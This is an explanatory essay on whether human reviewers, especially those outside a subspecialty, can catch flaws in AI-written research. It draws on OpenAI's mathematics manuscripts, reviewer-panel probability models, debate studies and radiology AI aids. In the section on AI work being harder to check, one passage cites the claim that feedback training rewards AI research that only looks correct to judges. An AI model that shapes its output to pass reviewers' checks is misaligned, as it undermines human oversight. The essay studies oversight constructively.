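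Conference reviewing involves a lot of chance. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and some reviewers are not experts on the papers they receive, but the experiments compared committees, not reviewers at different distances from a paper's subject. A more direct test would be to show one of the AI-written papers to its original authors, to researchers in a neighbouring area and to scientists in more distant fields.

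### Mathematics that specialists struggle to follow

Mathematicians can in principle settle whether a proof is right, so AI-written proofs are a good place to look for missed errors. An early example is First Proof, a set of ten research problems from ten subfields. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had needed weeks to months to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

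OpenAI first thought that its model had probably solved six of the ten problems, then reduced the number to at least five. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI had been confident about one proof but judged it incorrect after feedback from experts. One reversal in six fits the idea that experts closer to the subject catch more errors, but it could equally reflect more reviewers or more time.

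Working in the same subspecialty may matter more for knowing the literature than for following a proof. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom could immediately explain the label that outsiders had misunderstood, though he had missed the ten solutions in his own area.

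Scientific American reports a similar problem with a later OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts who studied it found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, although OpenAI's announcement had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. A mathematician from another subfield could check every line of such a proof and not notice the lack of proper credit.

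The largest case began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

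OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

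Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts detected the mistake behind the withdrawals. Who found the errors affects what the episode can show about checking work outside one's own subspecialty. A sign error is simple, but finding one deep in a specialised argument usually requires someone who can follow the argument.

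The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, because this count includes only errors that somebody noticed. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, and said that about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check step by step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the majority of results that had no computer-checked version.

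Experts close to a topic haven't always been able to help check AI research on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University also harshly criticised some of the texts, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before.

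Mathematicians can start using a result before its proof has been checked. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article from late November, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. It had not yet passed review.

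Even a computer-checked proof can need a specialist's attention. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In the study, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the computer-checked version did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the checked version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

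Nobody has compared how many errors mathematicians inside and outside a manuscript's subspecialty find in these 722 manuscripts. The withdrawn papers would suit such a test because their errors are known and came from real AI work. The organisers would have to recruit mathematicians who hadn't heard where the sign error was, and give them enough time to read the papers carefully.

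## Overseeing AI outputs that span several subfields

The worry that human checkers are too narrow to oversee AI rests on three claims:

1. An AI system can draw on many subfields in one answer.
2. A human checker knows only one or two of them well.
3. Checkers are less likely to catch a flaw that lies in the others.

If all three are true, flaws outside the checker's own subfields will survive review more often.

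In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) plausibly expect future AI systems to take on problems too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify. Most experts specialize in one field, though NASA's robot-arm experiment found some engineers who knew both robotics and aerospace.

The evidence for claim 3 is mixed. Bell and Patel's less specialised checkers reported serious discrepancies less than half as often as their more specialised colleagues, and chess players lose about one standard deviation of skill outside their own openings. But general radiologists lose very little on emergency head CT, and nobody knows whether the errors in FrontierMath came from reviewers working outside their field. Claim 3 is therefore most convincing for flaws that take specialised knowledge to see.

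AI-written work may be harder to check than human work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons: AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. If that is right, the flaws that remain after training will tend to be the ones those judges couldn't see.

### Three reviewers and one flaw

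A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reviewers could matter. In it, an AI system's answer contains one flaw, equally likely to be in immunology, statistics or chemistry. A reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the flaw if it is in their own subfield and a 40% chance if it is in one of the other two.

One reviewer catches the flaw with probability (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or 53%.

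If three immunologists each independently miss 20% of flaws in immunology and 60% of flaws elsewhere, the probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2³ = 0.008 in immunology and 0.6³ = 0.216 elsewhere. If a third of the flaws are in immunology, the group misses 14.7% of all flaws on average and catches about 85%.

With one reviewer from each subfield, each flaw is inside one reviewer's field and outside the other two reviewers' fields. The probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, so together they catch about 93% of flaws.

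Most of the improvement over a single reviewer comes from having three people. But the mixed panel misses half as many flaws as the three immunologists do in the same number of hours.

If misses are independent, a mixed panel can never do worse. Let *x* be the chance of missing an in-field flaw and *y* the chance of missing an out-of-field one. The same-field panel misses (*x*³ + 2*y*³) ÷ 3 of flaws and the mixed panel misses *xy*². These are the arithmetic and geometric means of *x*³, *y*³ and *y*³, and the arithmetic mean is never the smaller of the two. How much better the mixed panel does depends on the out-of-field detection rate:

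| Out-of-field detection rate | One reviewer | Three from the same field | One from each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 85% | 93% |
| 0.56 | 64% | 94% | 96% |

If reviewers lost as much accuracy outside their subfield as chess players do outside their specialty, a detection rate of 0.8 would fall to about 0.56, and choosing reviewers from different fields would make little difference. The rate outside the subfield might be 0.1 for an error such as an antibody that binds the wrong protein, which few outsiders would recognise. Mixing fields would then raise the chance of catching the error by 33 percentage points.

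The model also implies that the next reviewer can be more useful if they come from a different subfield. Suppose an immunologist has reviewed many such answers, and the developers have fixed everything she found. Only 14% of the remaining flaws are in immunology (0.2 ÷ 1.4). A statistician would catch 57% of the remaining flaws, compared with 46% for a second immunologist.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound answers, 27% of sound answers will draw an objection from at least one of three reviewers. Geijer and Geijer list a British study of breast MRI in which a second reader raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% but lowered specificity from 88% to 81%.

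### When reviewers miss the same things

Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. In a German study listed by Geijer and Geijer, one radiologist found 64% of the small nodules on chest CT, two found 79% and three found 87%. If their misses had been independent, two would have found 87% and three 95%.

The model can account for this by assuming that the panel does no better than its best-placed member on some share of flaws, and that misses are independent on the rest. Setting that share to about 30% roughly reproduces the nodule results.

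| Share of flaws with shared blind spots | Three from the same field | One from each field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 93% |
| 30% | 76% | 89% |
| All | 53% | 80% |

Shared blind spots lower both figures, but they lower the same-field panel's more. If its members always miss the same things, the second and third immunologists add nothing, while the mixed panel still has someone in the right subfield. The table assumes that both panels have the same proportion of shared blind spots, but people with different training probably have fewer.

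AI reviewers can also all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93 and missed seven. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems together may also have raised many mistaken objections.

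Using different AI models to check answers may matter more than using stronger ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from another developer detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On open-ended trivia questions, though, stronger checkers did better.

Letting reviewers confer can reduce the benefit of having several. In a Dutch study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, also on Geijer and Geijer's list, single readers found 33% of cancers. Pairs who read separately found 46%, but pairs who read together and reached a consensus found only 37%. The pairs who read separately also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 87% against 92%. Members of a panel looking for flaws should probably each write down their objections before discussing them.

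### Flaws between fields

Some flaws lie in how work from different subfields fits together. Suppose an AI system designs a drug study. The chemistry section correctly reports the total concentration of the drug in blood. The pharmacology section uses that figure as the concentration of free drug, meaning drug not bound to proteins, and otherwise calculates the dose correctly. The dose is wrong, even though a chemist would approve the first section and a pharmacologist would approve the second.

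Omissions raise a similar problem, because a missing control or an unstated assumption isn't in anyone's section. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which he had created by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

Nobody seems to have measured how often human reviewers miss flaws that fall between fields. The closest evidence comes from the robot-arm experiment, where engineers who knew both fields commented more on how the components worked together. Hansen and his colleagues reported an example of a flaw between fields, a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its computer-checked version. A mathematician could approve the paper and a computer could verify the formal proof without anyone comparing the two.

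Dividing an answer among specialists saves time but makes flaws where their parts meet easier to miss. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are of this kind, and each reviewer who reads the whole answer has a 20% chance of catching any one of them. The other flaws follow the original model, and misses are independent.

| Arrangement | Flaws caught | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 47% | 1 |
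| Three specialists read a third each | 64% | 1 |
| The same, plus a fourth person who checks only the joins and catches half of those flaws | 74% | 2 |
| Three specialists read everything | 84% | 3 |

When there is only enough time to read the output once, splitting it among reviewers is the better use of that time, even though this catches none of the flaws in how the parts fit together. With twice the time, adding someone who checks for those flaws gains another 10 points.

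### A large pool with few people for each niche

A panel with one specialist per subfield is possible only if those specialists exist and are available. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors across more than a hundred subjects, an average of fewer than ten per subject, and most subjects have many subfields.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 biologists, five in each of 200 niches, and each person has a 30% chance of being free in a given week. The chance of finding at least one free specialist in a given niche is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For an answer that spans three niches, the chance of covering all of them is only 58% (0.83³). Raising that to 95% would take 12 specialists per niche, or 2,400 biologists.

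Real pools of experts are less even, so popular topics will have dozens of experts and some niches none. Recruiting more people with doctorates in biology won't help much if most of them work on the popular topics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that AI agents can produce research faster and in larger volumes than people, so demand for reviewers could also grow quickly. Medicine is already short of subspecialists, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) gives this scarcity as the reason for its trial of AI-assisted care for complex heart patients.

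To plan its oversight, an organisation therefore needs to know how many available people can judge each niche. If it counts only its credentialed experts, it can't tell which answers it is unable to check.

### Matching reviewers and dividing the work

Boudreau and colleagues calculated keyword overlap for grant reviewers, and the same method could be used to match reviewers to AI outputs. The overlap is easy to calculate when reviewers have published, but it is little help in assessing a hospital doctor or an engineer who hasn't. Li's results on NIH panels suggest that matching improves judgment but also introduces some favouritism. No trial seems to have compared matched and unmatched reviewers on work with known flaws.

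Mixed panels take more hours, and their benefit depends on how they combine opinions. If one objection is enough to prompt a closer look, the mixed panel in the original model catches 93% of flaws. If the panel acts only when two of the three reviewers object, it catches 54%, hardly more than one reviewer alone, because two out-of-field colleagues will often outvote the one person who saw the problem. A sensible compromise is to have an extra specialist examine each lone objection. Geijer and Geijer report that in a 1978 American study of chest X-rays, a third independent reading to settle disputes reduced errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free interpretation.

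Asking reviewers to mark the parts they can judge takes almost no effort and shows which parts nobody competent has checked, though it doesn't make anyone better at finding flaws. It works only if people know their own limits. In the debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts' judgments were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the confidence threshold to 85 improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and left 28% of the judgments. Stated confidence therefore helps identify reliable judgments, but confident non-experts were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

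Specialists can sometimes be useful without judging the whole answer. Yin and colleagues consider multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialty, such as a diagnosis that could be cardiac, hormonal or infectious. They pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct option is the one from that specialist's field. A cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be able to rule out heart disease.

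These rejections can measure an AI system's accuracy. Suppose there are *K* options, and let *q* be the share of rejected cases in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A right answer always avoids it, and a wrong one avoids it with probability (*K* − 2) ÷ (*K* − 1). Solving for the accuracy *A* gives:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and *q* = 0.9, the system's accuracy is 70%. But a rejection carries less information than a known correct answer, so at that accuracy an organisation would need about 386 rejections to estimate it as precisely as it could with 100 known answers.

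The formula also magnifies errors in *q*. An error of one point becomes three points in *A* with four options, and nine with ten. The formula estimates how often a system is right on average, so it can't show whether a particular answer contains a flaw. Yin and colleagues tested it on finance and medical questions, but it can't be applied directly to a research proposal or a laboratory protocol, because neither has a list of options to reject.

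Mathematics has a stronger remedy. Once somebody has written a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so no reviewer has to follow the argument through several subfields. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. Writing the formal version also takes work, and most of OpenAI's main October results still lacked one in late November. Biology and medicine have no equivalent, since no program can confirm that an antibody binds the right protein.

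### AI help for judges who don't know the subject

If the right specialist isn't available, an AI system might supply the missing knowledge. But a judge who can't assess the answer may not be able to assess the AI's help either.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people who lacked specialist knowledge. Each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an older OpenAI model as much as they liked, and they knew it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

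Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted all its answers.

Overall accuracy doesn't separate the model errors that participants caught from the correct answers they rejected, and this distinction matters most for oversight. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, a detection rate of 38%, though in 20 of those 72 conversations the model had switched to the right answer. They also gave the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right. Accepting every model answer would have scored higher overall but caught none of the errors. Whether the checking was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

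Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference overall, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In a separate study by the same researchers, people who checked an AI system's answers through online research became more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

Carro and colleagues tested a fuller version of the two-sided approach, called debate. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and a non-expert judge chose between the claims. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after reading the debate. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong claim half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*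 (2025) also found that lay judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser.

Accuracy did improve in Carro's experiment, but it remained low. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Debate therefore helped people abandon mistaken beliefs without making them reliable judges.

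Written critiques may also help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged an AI system's answers to Chinese school mathematics problems. The system's own accuracy was 46%, while people reached 53% when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they assessed critiques of those answers. However, the model was small by current standards, and both human percentages could come from as few as 32 judgments, in which case the difference between them would be one answer.

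What an AI assistant shows people can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had ordinary online workers check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But the AI checker was unsure about 280 sentences, and on those it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Giving people just those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

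The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised individual workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and using them for the 280 sentences brought the accuracy of the whole process to 91.3%. The evidence improved workers' accuracy when the AI checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Also showing workers the checker's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the checker was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong.

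As the workers became more practised, their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The evidence then stopped helping, and a version that also showed the verdict and its confidence made them less accurate.

Experts can make the opposite mistake of trusting correct advice too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors often overrode an AI system's correct judgments of how other tutors praised students. People with no tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently and gained more from it, but both groups did worse than the AI system alone. An out-of-field expert could make either mistake, depending on whether they see themselves as an expert or an outsider.

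AI reviewers may also lack the knowledge that an out-of-field judge needs most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature journals, then tested whether an AI system could predict their verdicts. The system sometimes predicted that experts would disagree about a criticism they all accepted, because it didn't share their field's standards. A reviewer from another field might not share them either, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

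### AI aids for less specialised radiologists

Radiology has the best data on whether AI can make up for a lack of specialisation. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers assess prostate scans from 360 men, both with and without AI assistance. They checked the assessments against biopsies, surgery or at least three years of follow-up. The main measure was the probability that a reader rates a patient with significant cancer as more suspicious than a patient without it.

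The aid raised this probability by 5.3 percentage points for non-experts and 1.8 points for experts, who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year. Across all readers, it rose from 88.2% to 91.6%. The AI system alone reached 94.7%, so readers were still less accurate with the aid than the AI was by itself.

AI doesn't always narrow the accuracy gap between specialists and other doctors. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, an AI aid raised accuracy in identifying the cause of bleeding in the brain from 68% to 72% for doctors outside radiology and from 72% to 76% for radiologists. The first group reached the radiologists' unassisted level, but the gap between the groups remained four percentage points. For broken bones, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review of many studies, concludes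 that AI narrows the gap between inexperienced and expert readers of scans but doesn't close it.

These studies mostly divide readers by experience, and many of the less experienced readers were still in training. Few compare qualified general radiologists with subspecialists, so the studies give only indirect evidence of how much AI would help a good doctor outside their subspecialty.

An AI aid can make readers less accurate when it is wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, in which the AI aid missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers the aid missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at those cancers less.

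The researchers chose an unusually high share of wrong suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show that such aids do harm overall. An aid that raised sensitivity by 5 points on the cancers it marked and lowered it by 32 points on those it missed would lower overall sensitivity only if it missed more than about 14% of cancers.

Less experienced readers are easier to mislead. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. AI advice may likewise have the largest effect, good or bad, on people working outside their subspecialty.

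Asking people to decide before they see AI advice may not protect them from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly made some of the advice wrong. Radiologists who saw the wrong advice first followed it in 36% of cases. Those who had already made a correct diagnosis abandoned it in 34% of cases. Adding explanations reduced both rates. In the DeepMind experiment, however, showing the AI system's reasoning with its verdict made people rely on it too much. Explanations may help radiologists more than online workers because radiologists know enough to find fault with them.

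### When a specialist isn't needed

Reviewers can find many flaws in AI outputs without niche knowledge. Many general research skills carry over between subfields, as they did for Schunn and Anderson's psychologists, so an immunologist can probably notice an arithmetic slip in a chemistry paper. Suppose half of all flaws are general and every reviewer catches 80% of them. In the three-subfield model with independent misses, one reviewer then catches 67% of all flaws, and three from the same field catch 92%. One from each field catches 96%, so mixing fields still helps, but only by about 4 points.

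Many outputs fall within one subfield or are routine enough for a generalist to check. The results from emergency head CT suggest that sending everything to a subspecialist would use up scarce time for very little benefit. Geijer and Geijer conclude that radiology departments might do better to reserve systematic double reading for high-risk types of examination. An organisation that checks AI work could similarly use mixed panels for answers where a missed flaw would be dangerous and single reviewers for the rest. It would need a way to recognise the high-risk answers, which may itself take some specialist knowledge.

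Differences in strictness are easier to correct. If reviewers score work far from their own more generously, as Boudreau's did, an organisation can estimate that pattern from past reviews and subtract it. Scores from near and distant reviewers would then be comparable on average. The correction can't reveal a flaw that a distant reviewer missed, because it lowers that reviewer's scores for good and bad work by the same amount.
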